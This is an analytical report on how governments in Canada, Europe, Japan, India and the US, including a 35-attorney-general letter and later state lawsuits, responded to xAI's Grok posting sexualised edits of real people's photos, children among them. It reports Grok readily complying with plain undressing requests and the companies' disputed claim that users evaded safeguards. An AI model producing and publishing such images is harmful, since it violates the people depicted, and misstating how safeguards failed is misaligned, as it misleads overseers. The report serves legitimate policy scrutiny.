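# How governments outside the United States responded to Grok's sexual deepfakes, compared with the letter from 35 US attorneys general

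## What Grok did, and which companies could be held to account

Grok is a chatbot and image generator from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. It runs inside X, formerly Twitter, and has its own app and website. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, most of them women and some of them children, to show them in bikinis, in underwear or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Governments in Asia, Europe and Canada responded with access blocks, investigations, court orders and new bans. In the United States, 35 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, sent xAI a joint letter on 23 January 2026.

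### Three ways to reach Grok

Which company a government could pursue depended on which Grok service produced the image. The clearest account of these services is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports the outcome of an inquiry under Canada's federal privacy law. xAI operates the @Grok account on X. Anyone on X can tag the account in a thread, and it replies publicly in that thread. X Corp., which runs the platform, provides a separate chat function inside X. xAI also runs the standalone Grok app and website. Images from the chat function, app and website stay private unless the user shares them.

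xAI and X Corp. have been sister companies under one holding company since March 2025, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became that holding company's direct parent. Europe adds one more name. In the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom a Dublin company, X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), runs the platform in place of X Corp., according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) in a case about Grok. So a European authority had a company within the EU to deal with for the platform, but for the chatbot itself it had to deal with one in Palo Alto.

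The boundaries between X and Grok are less clear in use. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI rolled out an "Edit Image" button on pictures in X, including other people's. Clicking it took the user to the standalone Grok website, which edited the picture, and the user could then post the result on X.

### How the practice grew

xAI gave Grok the ability to make images in August 2024. In March 2025 it extended this to the @Grok account, and about a month later it let users have the account edit existing photographs. Trouble followed almost at once. In early May 2025 Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed users replying to women's photos with requests to undress them. Grok turned down requests for full nudity but returned the woman in lingerie or a bikini, usually in the same thread, as Newcombe described in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*.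 After the press coverage Grok began refusing such requests, Digital Camera World reported.

The refusals did not last. In July xAI switched to a newer model, Grok Imagine, which kept faces closer to the original photograph, making people in edited pictures easier to recognise. In August it added a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's own site. Requests for the @Grok account to undress people in pictures escalated through December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies algorithms.

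X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards by using innocent-looking words. AI Forensics maintains that users didn't need to get around them, because plain requests worked. Plain requests had already worked in May, which supports AI Forensics' account and means xAI had seven months' notice of this exact misuse. Both companies say they began their own investigation on 28 December, the day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls.

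On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data collected by an analytics company. Musk's post was probably not the only cause of the increase, since the edit button was a week old and the trend was already in the news.

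Many of Grok's altered pictures spread through public replies. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics study, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. The altered pictures therefore appeared under other people's posts, where those people's followers could see them and anyone could ask for a worse version. Older undressing apps give users a file that they must circulate themselves, whereas a short reply on X was enough to have the picture both made and published, at first for free.

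A 23-year-old student posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. On New Year's Day she found that one stranger had used Grok to remove him and put her in a bikini, and that another had then reduced the bikini to almost nothing. She and her friends reported the images and got no reply, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). When she reported another post by one of the two users, X replied that the post broke no rules.

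### How many images

Bouchaud tried to measure Grok's output, as did Conger and colleagues and two others. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted images over a single day, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated a total from a random sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the CCDH's method, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's raw counts.

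| Who counted | Period | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud, AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
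| CCDH, in Engadget | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, swimwear included | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

The two large totals average roughly 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour, so Oh's single day looks typical, or perhaps a little low. Oh also found that the five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour. The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues looked only for women and aimed to be conservative, while the CCDH counted anyone in swimwear. AI models did most of the sorting in at least three of the four counts. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, and Conger and colleagues reviewed a selection.

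Bouchaud found that 2% of the images, around 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Many of these people were fully dressed, so the figure is not a count of sexualised children. Bouchaud went through the images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or very young women in minimal attire. The widely repeated figure of 23,000 comes from the CCDH, whose software flagged 101 sexualised images of likely children in a sample of 20,000. Scaling up to 4.6 million images gives 23,338. Because the sample contained only 101 such images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could move the number further. The estimate is therefore reliable only as an order of magnitude. On 15 January, 29% of the flagged images of children were still accessible on X.

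The CCDH also did not establish how many of the 3 million images were made without consent. It did not look at the requests behind them, so the total includes images of invented people and, presumably, of some users who wanted a picture of themselves. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin read about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests to add or remove clothing on real women or minors without their consent. Most of the 3 million images therefore probably began as photographs of real people, though 500 posts are too few to estimate a total.

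All of these counts concern images posted on X. There is no figure for the standalone product, and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to produce one. X Corp. said it had removed 126 posts by 6 March 2026 after reports from users in Canada. Because that number covers only posts that those users reported and X agreed to remove, it gives little indication of the total. The commissioner took no position on how many images there were and noted that neither company denied they existed.

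### Sexualised, intimate, illegal

None of these studies shows how many of the images broke a law, because nobody has compared each of the millions of Grok images with a criminal definition. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, make this comparison for the material they receive, and IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes the procedure.

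Three terms recur in the legal responses. Nudification means using AI to alter a photo of a clothed person so that they appear undressed or nearly so. A non-consensual intimate image (NCII) is a nude or sexual image of a real person, genuine or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a child, which in many countries includes AI-generated imagery.

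With only the first edit, the bikini, the student's photo is an example of nudification. It is not CSAM, because she is an adult. It is NCII only if a picture of a woman in a bikini counts as "sexual", and definitions differ on that. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) defines sexual deepfakes by the lack of consent and the deliberate sexualisation of the body, which would include her picture. The EU directive on violence against women, as quoted by AI Forensics, covers fakes in which a person seems to be "engaged in sexual activities", so it does not cover a bikini edit, however many people see it.

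Other authorities left the question open or avoided it. In Britain it was already a crime to share an intimate image without consent, AI-made or not, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create or request one. Yet *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), an update from the British online safety regulator Ofcom, says only that the images on X "may amount to criminal offences". In Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco*, the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks called the position in the United States "pretty murky". The Privacy Commissioner of Canada instead asked whether the image was information about an identifiable person and whether that person had agreed to its use. Under that approach, a regulator can find a breach without deciding whether a bikini counts as intimate, although how sexual the image is still affects how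 sensitive the information is.

The law is much stricter for images of children. Britain prohibits even possessing an intimate image of someone under 18, whether real or artificial. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 is therefore the closest to a count of illegal images, but it too includes images of swimwear.

### What xAI changed, and when

xAI says it tightened its filters against sexualised images of minors around 4 January. The first restriction that users could see came overnight between 8 and 9 January, eleven days after the companies began their own investigation. From then on @Grok made images only for paying subscribers, as a notice from the account, quoted by Fortune (2026), told everyone else. The limit applied to the public replies alone. Free users could still go through the edit button, the app or the website, KEYT reported. AI Forensics found that paying users had accounted for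 22% of @Grok's images before the change and for practically all of them afterwards.

On 14 January X announced two further measures. @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, and this time the rule also applied to paying subscribers, as DW noted. X would also geoblock the creation of images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, disabling it only for users who appear to be in places where such images are illegal, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Because the law on bikini edits is so unsettled, X had considerable room to decide where the block applied.

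Accounts differ on when safeguards took effect on Grok's standalone app and website. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its filters to both on 14 January. Lawyers for the companies in the Dutch case wrote that worldwide safeguards had been in place "as of at least 20 January". Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private, and testers kept finding gaps for months.

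xAI introduced the wider paywall without an official announcement. Around 19 and 20 March, free users found they could no longer make images or videos with Grok Imagine, according to CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury*. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) reports that an xAI employee then confirmed the tool was for subscribers only "in the near term", and that the reason given was growth in the number of users. xAI presented what appears to be the same change to the Canadian commissioner as a safeguard against abusive images, and added that free users could still make a limited number of images in the chat tab. A paywall reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't limit what subscribers can produce.

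### Why the split decides which law applies

Laws on online platforms impose duties on services where people share content with one another. X must therefore deal with the risk from AI images posted there, as with any other post, but the laws may not cover an image that a user makes alone in the Grok app. Ofcom therefore opened its case against X under the Online Safety Act, the British law on illegal content online, and said it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images.

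The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, has a similar limit. The European Commission's investigation concerns Grok's functions as deployed in X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AI Forensics says Grok's own website and apps fall outside the law, and warns that pressure on X alone leaves the same capability available there. How far the law covers Grok within X is also open to argument. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X's three annual risk reports under the DSA never assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that each of the three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X should have assessed them all.

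Privacy law applies to personal information whatever kind of service handles it, so it can cover both companies and all three forms of Grok. In Canada, the companies argued that the user who types the request, rather than the companies, uses the photo. The commissioner rejected this defence because X Corp. and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of their business.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, told Bloomberg that Grok makes the images itself and so is not a passive publisher. If courts agree, Section 230 would protect X when users upload their own fakes but would not protect xAI when Grok generates them, leaving xAI more exposed to liability than X.

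## The letter from 35 US attorneys general

On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general sent a joint letter to xAI, led by those of Connecticut, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Utah, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some of the group had met the company a few days earlier. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania co-wrote the letter after that meeting, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change to Grok's Unchecked* (2026), so he had heard xAI's account of its safeguards before he asked for more.

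### What the attorneys general alleged

The attorneys general wrote that AI-made intimate imagery of real people concerned them "wherever it is made or found", according to the National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). They accepted that other AI tools had similar problems and that ill-intentioned users played a part. But they thought Grok deserved special attention because xAI had promoted the making and public spread of such imagery and had made this as easy as clicking a button.

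The attorneys general's main accusation was that Grok's ability to make non-consensual images appeared to be "a feature, not a bug". CNHI's *Pa.'s Sunday joins AGs' call on Musk's xAI to disable chatbot*, a newspaper report with long extracts from the letter, sets out their argument. They said xAI had developed its text models to hold explicit conversations and its image models to include a "spicy mode", and had repeatedly used these abilities to sell Grok.

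xAI could hardly dispute the premises, since it had advertised spicy mode. The conclusion is an inference, and the attorneys general worded it as one, with "seemed" and "appeared". Explicit AI images of invented or consenting adults are generally lawful in the United States. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* drew the line in the same place: explicit content becomes a problem when the adult has not consented or the person shown is a child. To prove the accusation in full, a state would have to show that xAI built Grok for the lawful market while intending, or at least accepting, the unlawful use.

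Singer, Chun and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Kelley Drye, read the accusation more mildly in *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They thought the attorneys general were accusing xAI only of falling short once the harmful use was plain, not of designing Grok for malicious purposes. That seems too generous to xAI, because the attorneys general also wrote that Grok seemed to encourage the behaviour "by design". The two readings would need different evidence in court, since dates and complaint records can show a slow response but proving intent usually takes internal documents.

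The attorneys general also cited reports that Grok had made thousands of images of children in minimal clothing, and they complained that X had not honoured people's requests to take images down. That complaint fits the experience of the student whose bar photo strangers altered.

The attorneys general also gave xAI some credit for the meeting and for its mid-January restrictions. In their announcements, they said the restrictions appeared to have reduced the volume of images, but none of the announcements gives a figure. They doubted that the restrictions had "completely solved the issues" and wanted assurance that the measures would work, last and apply consistently.

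### What they asked for

The announcements, including the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI over Grok's Creation of Nonconsensual* (2026), list four things that xAI was to explain how it would do:

1. Make sure that Grok can no longer produce non-consensual intimate images or CSAM.
2. Eliminate the images that Grok has already produced.
3. Act against the users who made them. Singer and colleagues add the detail that xAI was to suspend these users and, where appropriate, report them to the authorities.
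4. Let X users control whether Grok can edit their content.

The attorneys general also wanted xAI to do more than put image generation behind a paywall. Digital Policy Alert's *35 State Attorneys General sent letter to xAI regarding nonconsensual intimate images* (2026) lists this as a separate request, while Singer and colleagues include it in the first request.

The first request is the most demanding because the attorneys general wanted Grok to be incapable of producing the images. A filter that blocks most attempts to undress someone would not meet it. The fourth request would change the most for people who had never used Grok, because they would have a say before a stranger used it to edit their photos.

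The second and third requests concern harm already done. The attorneys general wrote that xAI had to do more than switch off such tools after letting them "run rampant for a time". They argued that the company could afford to set a standard for the industry because it had billions of dollars in investment.

The attorneys general used the word "demand" freely in their announcements, but the letter closed by requesting information as part of a continuing dialogue. xAI could have met the letter's literal terms by replying with a plan. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* asks for that plan "immediately", but no announcement mentions a date.

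### Who signed

The signatories represent 31 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands), according to the list in the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI over Grok's Creation of Nonconsensual* (2026). The common description "35 states" is therefore wrong. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI over Grok's Creation of Nonconsensual* (2026) gives the total as 33 and omits Delaware and South Dakota, probably because Maryland worked from an earlier draft.

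Nineteen states did not sign, among them California, Texas and Florida, the three most populous. California was already pursuing xAI by itself.

xAI and X Corp. were sister companies, but most of the announcements describe xAI as the owner of both Grok and X, and the District of Columbia addressed its demands to X. This imprecision matters little in a letter, but a state that sues has to identify which company did what.

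### What a letter can compel

The letter by itself imposes no consequences if the company does not respond. An attorney general has several ways to press a company, and the consequences of not responding depend on which one the attorney general uses.

| Step | What it is | If the company ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand letter | A written complaint with a request for action | No legal consequence |
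| Cease-and-desist letter | A warning to stop conduct that the sender considers illegal, usually with a threat to sue | No direct consequence, but a lawsuit becomes likelier |
| Civil investigative demand | A formal order, under a state statute, for documents or sworn answers | A judge can order the company to comply |
| Lawsuit | A claim that a court decides | The state can win by default |

The letter of 23 January was a demand letter. A civil investigative demand would have been more useful for finding out whether xAI intended what happened, because it can require a company to hand over internal messages and test results before a lawsuit begins. Attorneys general often keep such demands confidential, so a state may have sent xAI one without announcing it.

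Singer and colleagues noted that most of the signatories had announced no formal investigation and were relying on "their power of the pen and press". They added that attorneys general write such letters even where they have no clear path to enforcement. But William Tong of Connecticut announced that the signatories were "prepared to pursue all available legal remedies" if the abuse continued. His co-leader, Sunday, said he was encouraged by xAI's willingness to meet.

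### The laws behind the letter

How seriously xAI had to take Tong's warning depended on what those remedies were. Consumer protection law is the broadest. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can sue over them without finding a particular victim. The state must show that the company misled people about its product, so the case depends on whether the company's promises about safeguards were true. This avoids the unsettled question of whether a bikini edit counts as an intimate image.

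State laws on intimate images and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) address the pictures directly. EFF, a digital rights group, counts 48 states that specifically criminalise distributing non-consensual intimate images. Maryland also criminalises creating them. Michigan has made spreading pornographic deepfakes a crime and lets victims sue, and Washington's CSAM law includes fabricated depictions, according to the state's attorney general. Legislators wrote most of these laws with individual offenders in mind. To use one against xAI, a prosecutor would generally have to prove that the company itself made or distributed the image, with the knowledge or intent the statute requires. In many states, local prosecutors also handle most criminal cases, so the attorney general has a smaller role.

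The attorneys general gave most prominence to the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025. The act made it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report, a duty that SWGfL's *Setting a Global Standard for NCII Prevention* presents as a reason for companies to adopt shared detection tools. The removal duty became enforceable in May 2026, four months after the letter.

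The Act was a weaker threat than the announcements implied. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty, and the states have no power to do so. The duty applies chiefly to services that exist to host users' content, so it covers X but probably not the standalone Grok app. It takes effect once an image has been published and reported, so it does not stop Grok from making one. The Act also defines an intimate image by nudity or explicit sexual conduct, so X could leave the student's first bikini picture online without breaking the law.

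EFF makes the opposite objection, that the Act does too much. The group argues that the removal system threatens free expression, privacy and due process without properly addressing the harm. A platform risks a penalty for leaving an image up but none for deleting a lawful one, so it has a reason to delete whatever people report. That is a real drawback, though without a deadline a platform can fail to act on reports, as X did with the student's.

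### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Even a state with a suitable law faces two federal limits. One is Section 230, which shields platforms that carry other people's posts. It does not limit federal criminal prosecutions, but it applies in full to the state laws that attorneys general enforce.

The dispute over Grok is about who provided the image. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content is a provider of it, and courts have often asked whether the company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. xAI can argue that the user chose the photograph and typed the instruction. A state can answer that the unlawful part is the undressed body, which Grok added to the user's picture of a clothed woman. The state's argument looks stronger, especially for images posted by the @Grok account, which xAI operates.

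The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits what the states can prohibit. It protects sexual images of adults unless they are obscene, so a state could not ban spicy mode outright. Sexual images of children get far less protection. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that involved no real child, but it left in place a separate ban on sexual images made by altering pictures of identifiable children. The states' legal position is strongest on Grok's edits of real girls' photographs, which resemble those altered pictures.

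Bans on sexually edited photographs of adults are harder to defend in court. The highest courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld laws against sharing genuine intimate images, largely because sharing them exposes something private. A defence lawyer can argue that this reasoning does not apply to fakes, which expose nothing private. A state would reply that the humiliation is much the same and that viewers often cannot tell a fake from a real image.

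xAI has not waited for the states to test these limits. Earlier in 2026 it sued Minnesota, one of the signatories, in federal court over the state's ban on nudification technology, as So reported in *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images* (2026).

Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment helps a company much when it is accused of lying about its own product, because Section 230 does not cover the company's own speech and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. A state that wants to avoid disputes over either therefore has good reason to sue over xAI's promises.

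### What states and cities did

California and Arizona both opened investigations in mid-January, before the joint letter went out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. He demanded that the company stop the creation and distribution of CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. Arizona's Kris Mayes later signed the joint letter. Raúl Torrez of New Mexico, another signatory, announced plans for a state law on AI accountability.

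Winters (2026), the director of AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, urged the attorneys general to open public investigations at once and noted that regulators in India, Canada and Europe had already begun to act. Eight US senators had asked X and other AI companies on 13 January for information about "bikini" and "non-nude" images. The joint letter was one of several American responses that month, and it was milder than California's.

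xAI does not appear to have answered it publicly. The company may have replied in private, since it was already talking to some of the signatories. No state appears to have reached a settlement with it by early December 2026.

The city of Baltimore later brought its own lawsuit over Grok. Maryland's attorney general had signed the letter, but the city had not, so the suit is weak evidence of the letter's influence.

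Virginia and Oregon both signed the letter. On 23 November, exactly ten months after the letter, each state sued xAI, X Corp., SpaceX and related companies under its consumer protection law. Virginia filed in a state court in Richmond and Oregon in Multnomah County, which includes Portland. By then xAI had changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product". Part of his evidence is Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model's behaviour. These included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. Jones also argues that X misled the public in January when it announced limits on editing images of real people, because users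 could still make such images through the standalone app and website. The state wrote that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable", as Rankin reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026).

Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety, failing to disclose known risks and engaging in "unconscionable" practices. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports the figures in Oregon's complaint. From 2025 on, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. Reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026.

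The increase fits Oregon's account but does not prove it. xAI was adding filters that month, and better detection also leads to more reports. The share of unusable reports is more damaging, because better detection doesn't explain why nine in ten lacked the details investigators needed.

Both states want a judge to stop further violations and make the companies give up their profits from past ones. Virginia also seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number to be decided at trial. The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. A thousand violations would cost $2.5 million, a very small sum for SpaceX. If the court found that the company had misled a million Virginian users and counted each as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

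xAI answered that people had made the images by "deliberately violating" its terms and working hard to get round its safeguards. It said that it screens every prompt and every finished image and that it tightened its protections promptly. It has also taken users to federal court at least three times, So reported. This is the defence that the companies gave in Canada, and it has the same weakness: AI Forensics found that plain requests had been enough.

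### Whether the letter made a difference

The best argument that the letter mattered is that xAI will find it hard to claim nobody had warned it. Virginia's penalty applies to wilful violations, meaning those where the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. On 23 January the attorneys general quoted X's promise about edits of real people to xAI and wrote that they doubted it had solved the problem. Ten months later Jones sued over that promise.

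The letter also gave the signatories a common argument. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Dan Rayfield, the state's attorney general, called the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug", and Jones used nearly the same words in his complaint. The phrase is a cliché, but both men used it to make the same point about spicy mode, which suggests that they were working from the case the group had made in January. The group could also coordinate through a bipartisan AI task force that Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah had formed in 2025. The task force held its first meeting a week before the letter, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026).

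Attorneys general from both parties signed the letter, including Republicans from Utah, Kansas and Oklahoma, so xAI could not easily dismiss it as partisan. The 35 offices were also a larger threat than one because each could sue separately under its own statute. Singer and colleagues expected attorneys general to seek the same protections from other AI companies.

The letter cannot have caused xAI's main restrictions, because xAI had announced them nine days earlier. Virginia and Oregon did not need the letter to sue, since their own statutes allowed it, and California had shown that a state could move faster alone. According to Rankin, both complaints draw heavily on news investigations, which suggests that the states got little usable evidence from the dialogue with xAI. The threat of many suits had also shrunk by November. The two attorneys general who sued that month are both Democrats,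 and they did so only after xAI had left the requests unmet for ten months without penalty.

The objections are stronger than the argument from notice on what the letter achieved in 2026, but the notice it gave xAI may still matter in court. If Virginia wins, the court will have to decide which violations were wilful, and xAI will find it much harder to defend those that came after 23 January.

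## Government requests and warnings in Japan, India and Brazil

Japan, India and Brazil also wrote to X in January 2026, and their messages are the closest foreign counterparts to the letter from the US attorneys general. The three governments wanted much the same things and differed mainly in what they said would happen if the company did nothing.

In a request, a government asks a company to act or explain itself without attaching a penalty for refusal. In a warning, it names a legal consequence that it or a court can impose, such as a fine or the loss of a legal protection. Officials often speak of "all options" without having a usable one, so the power to impose a consequence matters as much as naming it. The attorneys general's letter was almost purely a request, although Tong's talk of legal remedies made it slightly more like a warning. Japan made a request and mentioned a mild next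 step. India sent a warning, while Brazil began with recommendations and turned them into orders about three weeks later.

| | Japan | India | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First message | 9 January | 2 January | 20 January |
| Addressee | X Corp.'s Japanese subsidiary | X's compliance officer for India | X |
| Main demand | Improve Grok's safeguards and answer written questions | Review Grok, remove unlawful images and report back within 72 hours | Stop sexualised images of children and of adults who have not consented |
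| Stated consequence | Possible non-binding guidance | Loss of immunity for users' posts | Further official or court action, then daily fines |
| Company's answer | None in the first week | Removals, and a promise to obey Indian law | Removals, which the authorities found insufficient |
| Position in late 2026 | No guidance known; planned penalties leave out deepfakes | No known loss of immunity | Orders made; no fine known |

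### Japan

The Cabinet Office, which oversees Japan's AI law, called in X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and asked for immediate improvements. It also gave the company written questions about how X prevented deepfakes and other images that violate people's privacy or intellectual property, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, disclosed the request a week later, on 16 January, and said that X had not replied. She said Japan would examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if the situation did not improve, according to Kaneko's *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

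The only option the government described in any detail was guidance under the AI law, which Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) mentions as a possible next step. Japan passed that law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025, chiefly to encourage the use of AI. Article 16 lets the state gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and then give companies guidance or advice. Article 7 tells businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. Neither article carries a penalty, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), so guidance to X would have been only a more formal request.

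Such guidance can still work. Japanese ministries have long relied on it, and a domestic company that expects to deal with the same officials for decades has good reason to comply. A company run from the United States has less to lose by refusing. The government took a similar approach with OpenAI in 2025, asking it to improve the video generator Sora after users made clips that closely resembled Japanese anime, so the mild response to Grok was not special treatment for X.

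Two days before Onoda spoke, X had announced its worldwide limit on editing real people into revealing clothing. The limit met part of the Cabinet Office's request, but X had not replied with the explanation the office asked for, and the government had little basis for judging whether the limit worked. Bernama reported that X's public response was a general statement that it removes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual nudity, categories that arguably don't include bikini edits.

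The government does not appear to have followed up with formal guidance to X, and the company does not appear to have published a reply. In July the government adopted *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), in which it promised to run Article 16 inquiries "in a more agile manner" and to keep the AI law itself under review. The plan noted that possible infringements of portrait rights had drawn public attention over the previous six months. It did not link this to Grok, though the period fits. The government also proposed more public advice services for people harmed by AI and measures to help companies set up proper complaint systems, both of which might have helped someone whose reports to X had gone unanswered.

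By autumn, officials were openly discussing the weakness of Article 16. A government working group on the law first met on 28 October, and one member said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not in others. Another pointed out that the article applies only once someone's rights have been infringed, so it is poorly suited to demanding information when harm is only likely. A draft of the group's conclusions, dated 18 November, acknowledged that some companies had not cooperated with Article 16 inquiries, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The draft does not name the companies, though X is an obvious guess after January.

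The working group proposes adding penalties for companies that refuse to report to the government or disobey an order. Companies would not be punished for building a dangerous model or failing to make one safe. Foreign services would be covered if enough people in Japan used them. These penalties would give the government a power very close to the one the Cabinet Office lacked in January, when it could not make X answer its questions.

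Yet the new power would probably not have helped with Grok's images. The working group wants binding rules only for highly capable AI and only for certain dangers, such as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. It would leave other harms to existing laws and guidelines. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines on 27 November, and that ministers hope to finalise it early and submit it to parliament. The article attributes the bill to rapid advances in AI and a rise in cyberattacks, and does not mention Grok.

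### India

India acted a week earlier and much more forcefully. On 2 January Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of the upper house of parliament, published a letter asking the IT minister to intervene over the trend on X. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that the IT ministry demanded a comprehensive review of Grok's safety features. The ministry's notice, also dated 2 January, went to X's chief compliance officer for India, a post that Indian rules require large platforms to fill. It gave X 72 hours to report what action it had taken.

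The Indian ministry told X that if it did not comply, it could lose its "safe harbour" and face action under several criminal and child protection laws. Safe harbour is an immunity under Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, similar to Section 230 in the United States, but a platform keeps it only if it follows the government's due diligence rules. These include acting against obscene material and images that invade someone's privacy.

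This is a serious threat to X, which hosts an enormous number of posts and could face a case over each unlawful one. It is less direct than a fine, because the ministry can assert that X has lost its protection, but a court would have to agree before X was liable for anything. As with Section 230, the immunity may never have covered pictures that Grok made itself, in which case X stood to lose its protection for everything else on the platform.

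X asked for more time, and the ministry extended the deadline to 7 January. Officials found the first reply inadequate because it described X's general policies and included too little about Grok. By 11 January, unnamed government sources were telling Indian reporters that X had admitted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised to obey Indian law. X did not publish a list that anyone could use to check these figures.

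Even if the figure of 3,500 removals is accurate, it is small. At the rate Oh measured on 5 and 6 January, Grok posted that many sexualised images worldwide in about half an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to X because the removals concerned only India. But deleting posts also left in place the tool that had made them, and the ministry had asked for a review of that tool.

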